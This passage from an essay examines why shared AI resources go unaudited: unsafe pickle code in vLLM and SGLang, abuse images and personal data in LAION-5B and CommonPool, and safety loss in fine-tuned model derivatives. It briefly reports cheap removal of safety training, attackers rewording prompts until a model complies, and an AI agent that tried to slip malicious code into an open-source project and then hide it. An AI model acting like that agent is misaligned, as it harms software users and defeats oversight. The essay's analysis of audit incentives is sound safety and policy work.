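Some of the code had spread by copying. The unsafe file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects. Oligo doesn't show where Meta, NVIDIA or vLLM got the pattern. They may have adopted it independently, because the messaging library they used offers it as a shortcut.

Copying code makes a fault harder to remove. When many programs depend on one library, its maintainers can fix a fault once and send everyone an update. A copied file gets no updates from the original, and a list of the program's dependencies doesn't show it. Meta's repair didn't fix the other servers, so Oligo had to report the flaw to each project in turn.

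Copying also makes code look better checked than it is. Suppose each team that checks a piece of code has a 50% chance of noticing a flaw in it. If six teams check it independently, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is under 2%. If two of the six copy the code without checking it, the chance rises to about 6%. An outsider who sees six well-known projects using the same code can't easily tell which teams checked it.

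### Trust, haste or ignorance

SGLang's developers may have copied the file because they assumed vLLM's developers had already checked it, which would be the bystander assumption. But they have not said what they believed, and a note of where a file came from doesn't show why anyone trusted it.

Oligo puts more weight on haste. It argues that open-source AI projects move very fast, value performance above everything else, and routinely borrow from one another. This is plausible, but Oligo is an outsider, and its product is meant to catch what hurried developers miss.

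Oligo also says that documentation rarely warns about methods like this one. Developers have little excuse for not knowing that pickle itself is dangerous, however. *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* (2014), a blog post, quotes what it calls a "big red warning" in Python's manual, which told programmers never to unpack pickled data from an untrusted source. It is more plausible that they didn't know the shortcut uses pickle, because its name doesn't mention it. The manual for PyZMQ, the messaging library, now warns that using the shortcut means trusting the sender to run any code, but developers who adopted it earlier may not have seen that warning.

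Alternatively, some developers may have understood the risk and expected the server to run on a private network, where every message would come from a trusted machine. The response from vLLM's maintainers fits this explanation. Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of known flaws, the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine because it was already off by default and the repair would have required extensive changes. They advised anyone still using that engine in the affected way to keep it on a secure network.

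The code was reasonably safe under that condition, but whoever installed it had to make sure the condition was met. Oligo found thousands of connections of this general type open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. It doesn't say how many ran the unsafe code. As in the Log4j case, the danger came from a combination, here the server and an open network.

Events after the report help narrow down the explanations for SGLang. Once its maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis, they knew about the risk and knew that earlier checks had missed it. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, announced three more flaws in SGLang, all involving pickle. A CERT/CC notice in May described another three. Two notices in July, one of them from CERT/CC, added seven more, six of which were in the CERT/CC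 notice. At least eight of these 13 flaws came from unpacking data unsafely.

SGLang's version 0.5.10 fixed the March flaws. CERT/CC had no fix to announce for the other ten and had received no response from the maintainers. By mid-July the maintainers had begun to replace pickle throughout the program, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), but pickle was still the default. Lack of time or a preference for other work explains this delay better than ignorance or misplaced trust, although much of the faulty code may date from before Oligo's report.

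The flaws weren't especially hard to find, either. Orca Security says it found the March flaws during a focused audit of programs for serving AI models. Another firm, Antiproof, independently found one of them and reported it to SGLang the day before Orca published. Oligo's report had shown both firms where to look. Searching is also getting easier. Antiproof's *Find zero-days* credits the company's discoveries to an AI system that works on its own.

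### Plenty of money, but for what?

AI inference servers attract far more money than OpenSSL did before Heartbleed. The people behind vLLM founded Inferact, which raised $150 million in January 2026 at an $800 million valuation (SiliconANGLE, *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM*, 2026). SGLang's creators launched RadixArk in May with $100 million from investors including AMD and NVIDIA's venture capital arm (Chowdhry, *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding*, 2026).

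The unsafe code was written before this money arrived. A shortage of staff may have contributed to the mistake when vLLM was a university project, but Meta and NVIDIA made the same mistake, and neither was short of money. SGLang's seven July flaws became public more than two months after RadixArk announced its funding. That is only weak evidence that the money didn't help, because a new company needs longer than that to hire people and rebuild a program. Investors also expect the company to win customers. If customers choose a server for its speed, the company will spend the money mainly on speed, just as OpenSSL's contracts paid for features and certificates.

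SGLang has the kind of large user that should audit it under Varian's model. Its GitHub page listed xAI, NVIDIA, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud service among its adopters. These companies may have audited their own copies without telling anyone. They may also have had a cheaper way to protect themselves. If the company with 1,000 at stake in the earlier example can remove 99.9% of its risk by keeping its servers on a private network, its stake in the audit falls to 1, and the audit is no longer worth the cost. The small users who relied on that company then get no audit, including those whose servers are open to the internet.

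The audits that became public came from Oligo, Orca and Antiproof, which are all security companies. Publishing a flaw advertises their services, so they can profit from an audit without charging the people it protects. This partly solves the free rider problem, though it rewards only audits that find a flaw.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

A training dataset is a collection of examples that an AI model learns from. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, contains about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, along with their captions. LAION took the links and captions from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and users have to download the images from the original sites. Developers trained the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of LAION's data.

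*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the dataset contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university institute that studies harm from technology, found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*). The team had searched more than 32 million entries (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023), about half a percent of the dataset.

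The researchers used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, instead of looking at the pictures themselves. A Canadian charity checked the matches where possible. Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that PhotoDNA allowed about five queries a second by default. Checking all of LAION-5B at that rate would take 37 years, so the team had to concentrate on the entries most likely to be illegal.

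A casual reader of the dataset would almost certainly have missed the suspect links that LAION eventually removed. There were 2,236 of them, about one in every 2.6 million entries, so a person who examined a million entries at random would have had only a 32% chance of seeing even one.

Some people who worked with the dataset doubted that it was clean. LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such images in their datasets as early as 2021, in public chats that 404 Media found. A researcher who asked about illegal material in LAION-5B was told that LAION had tried to remove it but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", 404 Media reported. In August 2022, a user flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets. One of the dataset's engineers answered in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway, according to an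 article in the AI Incident Database. A researcher who had seen the complaint tipped off Thiel.

Thiel told Hendrix that people in the field knew something of the problem from anecdotes, but nobody had measured it. That is closer to diffusion of responsibility than to a false belief that somebody had checked. The law also kept people from looking. Thiel said researchers may not search for abuse images on their own initiative and must report any they find. His institute already had access to PhotoDNA because it scanned all the social media material it collected.

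LAION withdrew the dataset at once. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, and so could not act sooner. With help from child-protection organisations, it compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints of known or suspected child abuse images, and it released a cleaned version in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised the improvements.

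Thiel and LAION disagreed about the size of the problem. Thiel's gut feeling in 2023 was that the true number could be two to five times what his team had found. LAION argued that its 2,236 matches refuted talk of many thousands, and that more than half of the matched links were probably dead. But its comparison could find only images the organisations already had on file, so the dataset could have contained more illegal images than that.

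LAION wrote that open datasets should be "subject to continuous scrutiny by the broad community", which is Linus's Law applied to data. It relied on its own filters before the release, and its researchers advised against using the dataset in products without careful investigation. So LAION left part of the checking to users, while users may have relied on LAION's filters. The scrutiny came after more than a year, from an institute that wasn't using the dataset to build anything.

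### Newer audits

CommonPool, an even larger collection of 12.8 billion images and captions, came out in April 2023. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited it two years later in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, by which time people had downloaded it and its related datasets 2.2 million times. Almost all of the auditors were at universities, and one also worked for Amazon. They wanted to know what personal information the dataset contained, to work out which privacy laws applied.

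The researchers examined a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. Software read the text in the images and flagged anything that looked like a name, an identity number or a similar detail. Because the software made many mistakes, the researchers checked the flagged entries by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

Counting the résumés, for example, took a lot of work. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, and the team could download 3,634 of them. Removing fakes and illegible images left 805, and the team matched 168 of these to a person online, usually on LinkedIn. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full dataset, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, since a keyword search misses some résumés and not everyone has a public profile. The team also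 estimated that the dataset's automatic face-blurring had missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

Human Rights Watch (2024), an advocacy group, had also found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B. LAION removed the links it received, though it said many of them contained no sensitive information.

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, reported on NudeNet, a much smaller dataset of just over 700,000 images used to train software that detects nudity. The charity says in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that nearly 680 of the images showed known or suspected abuse, or other harmful material involving minors. The dataset had been available since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it, or used a tool trained on it.

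The dataset's size does not explain why it took six years to find the problem images. They made up about one in a thousand, so a random sample of a thousand images would have had a 62% chance of including at least one, although the person checking might not have recognised it. The charity relies on donations and does this work to protect children. Unlike most of the dataset's users, it had access to a system for identifying known abuse images.

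Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive without knowing what was in it, and Google suspended his accounts. His report led to the dataset's removal, but he was locked out for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Other developers who hear his story may well avoid such datasets or keep quiet about what they find.

### Why a rich user might not look

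The search of LAION-5B took a small team about four months. Stability AI, which had funded the dataset's development, could surely have paid for that, and so could Google. Free riding only partly explains why such companies would leave a dataset unaudited. An image generator trained on LAION-5B still makes good pictures, and most of the people the dataset harms don't use it. A company might therefore skip the audit even if it were the only user and had nobody to free ride on. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

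An audit can also be expensive because of what it finds. Suppose it costs 1 and has a 10% chance of revealing something that would force a company to scrap a model worth 100. The expected cost is 11, unless the problem would have come out anyway. A company might also think it legally safer not to know what its data contains. Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was sure what the law required of people who unknowingly held such images among billions of others, and that the laws usually dealt with more intentional conduct.

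Large users sometimes audit a shared dataset and act on the result. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's audit of a LAION dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and that in 2022 the company decided not to release Imagen, a model it had built on that data. Holding the model back protected Google's reputation but did not clean the dataset for other users.

### Documentation and popularity

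Popular datasets do seem to get more complete documentation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied the 7,433 datasets on Hugging Face that had a written description, called a dataset card, in March 2023. Of the 100 most downloaded, 86.0% had cards with something in all five sections that Hugging Face's community recommends, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Less than a third of all datasets on Hugging Face had cards, but those datasets received 95% of all downloads.

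In this comparison, 86% of popular datasets and 7.9% of unused ones had complete dataset cards. Every dataset had at least some documentation, although later writers sometimes report the figures as the share with any documentation. The cause of the difference is unclear. Publishers may write better cards once many people use their data, people may prefer well-described datasets, or large organisations may be better at both documenting their data and attracting users.

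Still, somebody did visible work on the popular datasets, which counts against the idea that everyone neglects widely used resources. A dataset card records what the publisher knows and chooses to write down, whereas an auditor searches the data for things the publisher may have missed. The most popular cards gave only 2.1% of their text to the section on social impact, biases and other limitations.

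CommonPool is a good example because its documentation was unusually frank. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced it, said it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data" in the dataset. CommonPool's creators had also tested their face detector and found that it missed more than 9% of faces, so a careful reader could have worked out that the dataset would contain huge numbers of unblurred faces. But the documentation couldn't include a count of passports or résumés, because nobody had counted them. These disclosures suggest that users who read them had no reason to believe that someone had checked everything.

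Hugging Face is much larger now than it was then. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted about a million datasets in September 2026, of which 71.1% had a card, compared with 58.2% in Yang and colleagues' data. Both figures include cards with nothing useful in them. The new paper cites a study of 11,682 popular cards in which only 3.47% described where the data came from. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found information about the source in 18% of 321 cards. The two studies used different methods, so the gap doesn't show a decline, but in both, most cards didn't describe the data's source, which an auditor would want to know first.

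### Faults that nobody has defined

Programmers mostly agree that a library shouldn't let strangers run code on a server, but there is no such agreement about most faults in data. Abuse images are illegal nearly everywhere, but a résumé is harder to classify. European privacy law covers personal information even when it is publicly available, while California's law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. Hong and colleagues point out that a job seeker who posts a résumé hasn't agreed to its use in training an AI model. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same file is a fault.

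A dataset of links also changes after its release. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in Hong and colleagues' sample of CommonPool no longer worked, and about 30% of the LAION-5B links that Thiel's team checked were dead by late 2023. An auditor therefore can't always see the images an earlier model was trained on, whereas the version of OpenSSL that contained Heartbleed is still available to read.

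Repairing a shared dataset is also awkward. A software fix usually reveals the flaw, which is harmless to people who have installed the fix. A public list of the links removed from LAION-5B would have been a guide to illegal images. LAION's cleaned version therefore left out about 65 million entries, most of them harmless, so that nobody could find the illegal links by comparing it with the old one. Nobody could make people delete their old copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority hosts the data. The repair also didn't change models already trained on the images.

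Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because it was public, and he suspected that other generative models had similar problems in data that outsiders couldn't examine. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs may encourage developers to disclose even less. A company that keeps its training data secret avoids public criticism like that LAION received, and its users have to rely on what the company says the data contains.

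## Base models

A base model is a large trained AI model that other people adapt or build products on. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send the model requests, usually for a fee.

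A derivative is a model made from a base model by further training, merging or compression. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing adapted models, counts about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face. The count includes only models that their publishers labelled as derivatives, so the true number is probably higher.

A fault in a base model can reach thousands of products, as Heartbleed did through OpenSSL. But an auditor can't read a model the way a programmer reads a library, and an audit result for the base model may not hold for the version people use.

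### What an auditor can examine

Heartbleed was visible in OpenSSL's source code, but nobody can find a fault in a model by reading its weights. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's behaviour comes from its training data, not from logic that a person wrote. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can still use the weights to design stronger test attacks and to study how the model works inside.

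Auditors mostly test a model by sending it requests and judging its answers, so they see only a sample of its behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests of a certain kind. A test with 30 such requests has a 74% chance of missing the problem, and one with 330 has about a 4% chance. If a product using the model receives a million such requests, it will give about 10,000 harmful answers. Larger samples also do little to protect against an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the model complies.

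### Whether a result carries over to derivatives

People often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning makes models less safe even when the examples are harmless. They fine-tuned four open-weight models (LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) on ordinary conversations, using four methods that each train only a small number of new parameters. After discarding versions that no longer worked properly, they had 235 variants. They gave each variant 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and another AI model judged whether the answers were safe.

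Before fine-tuning, the share of safe answers ranged from 55% for Mistral to 94% for LLaMA. Fine-tuning lowered it by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The standard deviation of the changes ranged from 3 to 11 points, depending on the method. LLaMA's derivatives stayed fairly close to the original, while Mistral's varied widely. Only Gemma's derivatives were significantly less safe on average. Answers to requests about fraud and privacy violations became less safe overall, while those about malware became safer.

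The base model's score was therefore a good guide to the average derivative but unreliable for some individual ones. The riskier methods are also rare in practice. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of almost 50,000 models on Hugging Face that people had adapted with lightweight methods, and 96% used LoRA, one of the two safer methods in the experiment. However, the researchers deliberately chose clean training data, and people who adapt models for their own products may be less careful.

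Other experiments found larger effects. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that across five model families, fine-tuning for ordinary tasks raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 32% to 40%. In *NeST* (2026), the share rose from 45% to 54% across ten derivatives. Both teams were presenting repairs for the damage, so they had a reason to choose cases that needed repair. *SafeTune* (2026), which compares such repairs, found that the damage varied substantially with the model and the subject of the training data.

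In both *SafeGene* and *NeST*, the base models often failed even before fine-tuning, so an audit of the base would have revealed much of the problem. Some knowledge about a base model also helps make its derivatives safer. *NeST* located the parts of each base model that mattered most for safety, then retrained the same parts in the derivatives. The share of attacks on the derivatives that succeeded fell from 54% to under 1%.

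A test of the base model's refusals is of little use once someone has deliberately removed them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite research in which people undid a large model's safety training with less than $200 of computing. They conclude that a safety evaluation of a released model does not transfer to its derivatives. Their conclusion is convincing for deliberate tampering but too broad for ordinary fine-tuning, given the results for LLaMA.

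A product can also behave differently from its base model even when nobody has changed the weights. Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose developers did this with material on biological threats. The model could still answer questions about those threats when given a document containing the answers. A product that lets the model search the web may supply such documents. Products can combine models, tools and data in many ways, and most combinations have too few users to make an audit worthwhile.

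### What a partial result is worth

Under the earlier model, auditing a base model seems worthwhile even if the audit reveals only some of the faults in its derivatives. Suppose 2,700 people have made derivatives, each with 0.5 at stake in the safety of their own. A unit of auditing again costs 1 and removes about 63% of the remaining risk that it addresses.

| Share of each derivative's risk that comes from the base model | Joint stake in auditing the base | Best amount of auditing |
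|---|---|---|
| All | 1,350 | 7.2 units |
| Half | 675 | 6.5 units |
| A tenth | 135 | 4.9 units |

Halving the base model's share of the risk reduces the best amount of auditing by only 0.7 units. Like the small users in the earlier examples, none of the 2,700 people would do any of this auditing alone. If half the risk comes from their own changes, each of them has only 0.25 at stake in those changes, and nobody else benefits from an audit of them. Faults that fine-tuning introduces may therefore go unexamined even if all 2,700 cooperate, unless a derivative has many users of its own.

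### Who has a reason to pay

The developer of a closed model has the best reason to audit it. The developer can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay, so it can charge every customer and spend some of the money on testing. If customers would leave after a serious failure, the developer has a stake in part of their losses as well as its own. It can also repair the model after release. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

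But a developer that finds a fault in its closed model can fix it without telling anyone, and gains little by disclosing the fault. Customers then have trouble telling a thorough audit from a superficial one, so they are less willing to pay extra for a thorough one. Some developers pay for outside testing and describe it. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, note that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers simulated attacks by several external organisations. A developer of a closed model can also ignore harm to people who aren't its customers, unless the law or bad publicity gives it a reason to care.

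An open-weight developer bears the same expense, but people who download the model owe it nothing. It may still profit from the model by selling computer chips or hosting, or by improving its reputation. Publishing a fault is riskier for this developer because it can't recall or update the copies people already have. Releasing a corrected model doesn't fix models derived from the old one, because their makers would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version. Until they did, publishing the fault would mostly help attackers.

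Casper and colleagues examined what developers reported about safety for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025. The developers of six families mentioned selecting training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to be harmful. No developer reported training a model to resist such tampering or releasing it in stages.

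The ten developers included Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Alibaba, so lack of money is a poor explanation. Some may have done tests that they didn't report. Casper and colleagues also suggest that effective safeguards may not exist yet, and say that private companies have limited incentives to develop them. Google, like OpenAI, sells closed models, but it reported no test like OpenAI's for its open-weight Gemma 3. OpenAI's tests are therefore weak evidence that a company with a valuable closed product is more careful about its open models because a scandal could hurt both.

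Large companies that build products on a model also have a lot at stake, but they have most reason to test their own product, with its particular instructions, tools and data. The results may be of little use to anyone else. These companies may also replace the model soon. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that users of open models often move to the latest one as soon as it beats its predecessor.

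Such short use makes an audit less valuable. A company with 1,000 at stake over a year has only 250 at stake if it will replace the model after three months. It will then do 5.5 units of auditing instead of 6.9, which raises the chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.4%. A user with 10 at stake over a year will do 0.9 units instead of 2.3, which raises the chance of failure from 10% to 40%. Quick replacement therefore adds much more to the chance of failure for small users, many of whom would not have audited the model anyway.

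People who adapt models in their spare time or for small companies have little at stake and little time. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, almost two-thirds of model publishers said deadlines often or always kept them from documenting a model fully. A safety test usually takes longer than documenting what one already knows.

Academics get credit for finding faults and inventing fixes, and the experiments on fine-tuning show what such work can achieve. Repeating a standard test on every new model earns less recognition, though it might help users more. Academics also lack hardware. Taraghi and colleagues kept to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters partly because they shared their university's computers.

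Open-source code costs almost nothing to run, but a large model needs expensive hardware, so Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call open models impure public goods in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. This hardware also makes auditing more expensive for the people most willing to do it. Tan and colleagues also object that when volunteers create evaluations, much of the benefit goes to large firms, including those that sell closed models. If so, the firms with the most at stake are free riding on volunteers who have far less at stake.

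Volunteers who test open-weight models can also run into legal trouble, a risk that people who read OpenSSL's code don't face. Casper and colleagues write that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their models in good faith, and that some hinder such tests with legal terms or technical obstacles.

### Do adopters think somebody has tested the model?

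There is little evidence that adopters rely on other people's testing. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) asserts that a platform's reputation and a model's download count can lead users to overlook warnings, but gives no figure for how often this happens. The paper is also about harmful code that comes with a model, rather than the model's own behaviour.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that 39 of 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models would feel more comfortable if the model came from a site like Hugging Face, which scans uploaded files for security problems. The sample was small. Their answer is partly reasonable, because the scans do take place, but a scan looks for files that could attack the user's computer. It doesn't test whether the model gives dangerous advice, and a user who reads a "safe" label as covering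 both would be assuming that someone else had checked the advice.

The survey by Ajibode and colleagues is more informative. They questioned 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 programmers who use such models in their software. One question was how respondents verify the base model they work with.

| Method | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the platform, such as tags and model cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
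| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Most people in both groups relied on what others had written or on a good reputation. But the question came up in a discussion of where models come from, so many may have been thinking about which base model they had, not whether it was safe. Ajibode and colleagues think people may lack the tools or incentives for deeper checks, so this reliance could come from the difficulty of checking or from free riding, as well as from misplaced trust.

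Other answers are evidence against the bystander assumption. Both groups ranked "likes" and similar signs of popularity last among their reasons for choosing a model. The users' most common worry, which 42.1% put among their top three, was that a model would perform worse than its publisher claimed. Many said they ran their own small experiments when the documentation was incomplete. People who worry about exaggerated claims presumably don't assume that somebody has verified them.

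Only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users the researchers contacted took part, and careful people may be more willing to answer a survey about documentation. The users worried mostly about whether a model would work well for them. Only 18.9% chose security flaws as one of their top three concerns, and 20.0% chose hidden biases. A programmer may test a model thoroughly for accuracy but never test how it responds to dangerous requests.

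*The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study with eight computer science researchers, also found them sceptical of what companies said about their own models. Some tested models on their own data. They trusted their peers' judgement more than any other source. That is sensible if the peers have tested the models, but colleagues can also pass around a recommendation that none of them has checked.

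Members of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models on their own computers, share software for evaluating models. Lee and colleagues studied 134 discussions there and found that members chose open models for reasons such as privacy, reliability and control. Some also wanted models that would answer requests other models refuse. These users see a refusal as a fault, so more testing by them would not necessarily make a model safer.

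None of these studies asked people directly whether they believed someone else had tested a model for safety. Researchers could easily ask this and compare the answers with the tests that developers had published.

### What model cards record

A model card is a description that a publisher puts on a model's page, usually covering what the model does, how it performs and what its limits are. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields about safety, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses.

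The safety information was often too vague to check. A publisher might warn in the model card that the model "may generate harmful content" without saying how anyone had tested it or under what conditions it failed. Many publishers also left out which other models had influenced theirs, for instance by generating some of its training data, so users can't tell whether a fault in one of those models might have carried over.

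More popular models did not have more thorough cards. Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many words a card contained about safety and governance, while the developer's identity mattered more. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that popular datasets on Hugging Face had more complete documentation, because that study compared widely used datasets with ones that nobody had downloaded, while Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500 models. Publishers may write a proper card once they have some users, but not a more thorough one when they have ten times as many. Word count is also a crude measure of thoroughness.

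Mamirov and colleagues reviewed 100 model cards from Hugging Face and judged whether each topic was absent, merely mentioned or covered in detail. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, performance and hardware needs. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. Publishers have an obvious reason to write about performance, since it attracts users, and they get less credit for carefully describing failures.

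This team also built an automated system in which three AI models search public sources and vote on how complete a developer's documentation is. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Such a system could show users which tests a developer has not reported, which should correct the belief that someone else has checked. However, it can't measure the quality of the tests that were reported.

Even a perfect model card for a base model helps only people who know they are using that model. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, fewer than a third of publishers and fewer than a third of users had been able to trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Undocumented base models were among the most common obstacles, named by 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of users.

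### Many eyes on open weights

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter in favour of open-weight models. The signers argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety because a broad community can examine an open model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compare open models to open-source software, which they say showed that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

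This is Linus's Law applied to models, and part of it is clearly right. Outsiders can run experiments on open weights that would require the developer's permission on a closed model. Taraghi and colleagues made 235 variants and published the results without needing anyone's permission. Casper and colleagues agree that open-weight models allow more open research and testing, and cite the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The signers are also right that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

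The comparison with open-source software is limited, however, because a model's weights are much harder to examine than source code. Even in OpenSSL, whose source anyone could read, Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years. Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data or the details of their tests, so outsiders can lack much of what they need for an audit. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that people should judge the openness of each component separately, because openness about one doesn't imply openness about the others.

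Finding a fault in a base model also achieves less than finding one in a shared library, where one update can fix the fault for everyone who installs it. The letter's signers concede that a developer cannot control an open model after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse."

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Researchers have no standard procedure for testing how a model behaves after tampering, and they don't know which kinds of tampering to include. They can't yet evaluate thousands of models reliably, or trace which model came from which across a site as large as Hugging Face. More volunteers would help with some of this work, but until better methods exist, they may all run the same inadequate tests and miss the same faults.

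The signers include many of the companies that could most easily pay for those methods. In the letter, they ask the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models. The request is reasonable if evaluation is a public good, but it also suggests they don't expect the community to provide enough evaluation on its own.

### Testing at public expense

Unlike private companies, governments are supposed to care about harm to everyone, including people who never use a model, which gives them an additional reason to audit it. They can also pay for audits through taxes, which prevents free riding, and publish what they learn.

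The UK's AI Security Institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites one of its reports, on AI agents that used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and followed their instructions in unintended ways. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done. A company that found such behaviour in its own model might not have disclosed it. Several institute staff also helped write the list of 16 open problems, which anyone can use.

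The US government has a voluntary programme to review the safety of AI models. Little was publicly known about it when MacCarthy wrote in August 2026, but it apparently excluded open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a group representing smaller technology companies. If the exclusion works as he describes, the government is reviewing the models whose developers already have the strongest reasons to test them and omitting those with the weakest private incentives for testing.

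One argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model is pointless, since anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, and that this is no reason to leave them out. A better reply is that most people who adapt a model aren't trying to make it dangerous, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that testing the base model is informative about many of their versions. For the others, a government could test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The results would be most useful before release, while the developer could still keep the weights private.

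The European Union relies on legal duties, and its AI Act places the strictest ones on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶. Chae and colleagues point out that these laws require developers to disclose safety risks mainly for models above the thresholds. That makes sense if only the largest models are dangerous, but it lets the publishers of many widely downloaded smaller models decide what to document.

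Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine companies that break the rules. The Commission's guidelines suggest that someone who modifies such a model should normally take on some of the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The light fine-tuning in Taraghi and colleagues' experiment used a tiny fraction of that, yet made some models noticeably less safe. Most people who publish derivatives will therefore have no duty under these rules to test what they changed.

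Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should certify models and decide how widely each may be available. Outside auditors would have access to the more capable models, and developers would have to show whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining. The most capable models would not be available for download. Whoever controlled them could then monitor and repair them, but only researchers approved by the developer or regulator could run the independent experiments that open weights make possible.

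A more modest scheme would test popular derivatives directly. Giving 330 harmful requests to each of the 2,700 derivatives of those four small models would mean generating 891,000 answers, which takes little computing with models that small. Hugging Face or a public institute could run the test and post each result on the model's page, along with a list of what nobody had tested. The test would miss rare faults, and publishers might train their models to pass it. Testing how each model responds to tampering would take far more computing, because the auditors would have to retrain it, probably in several ways.
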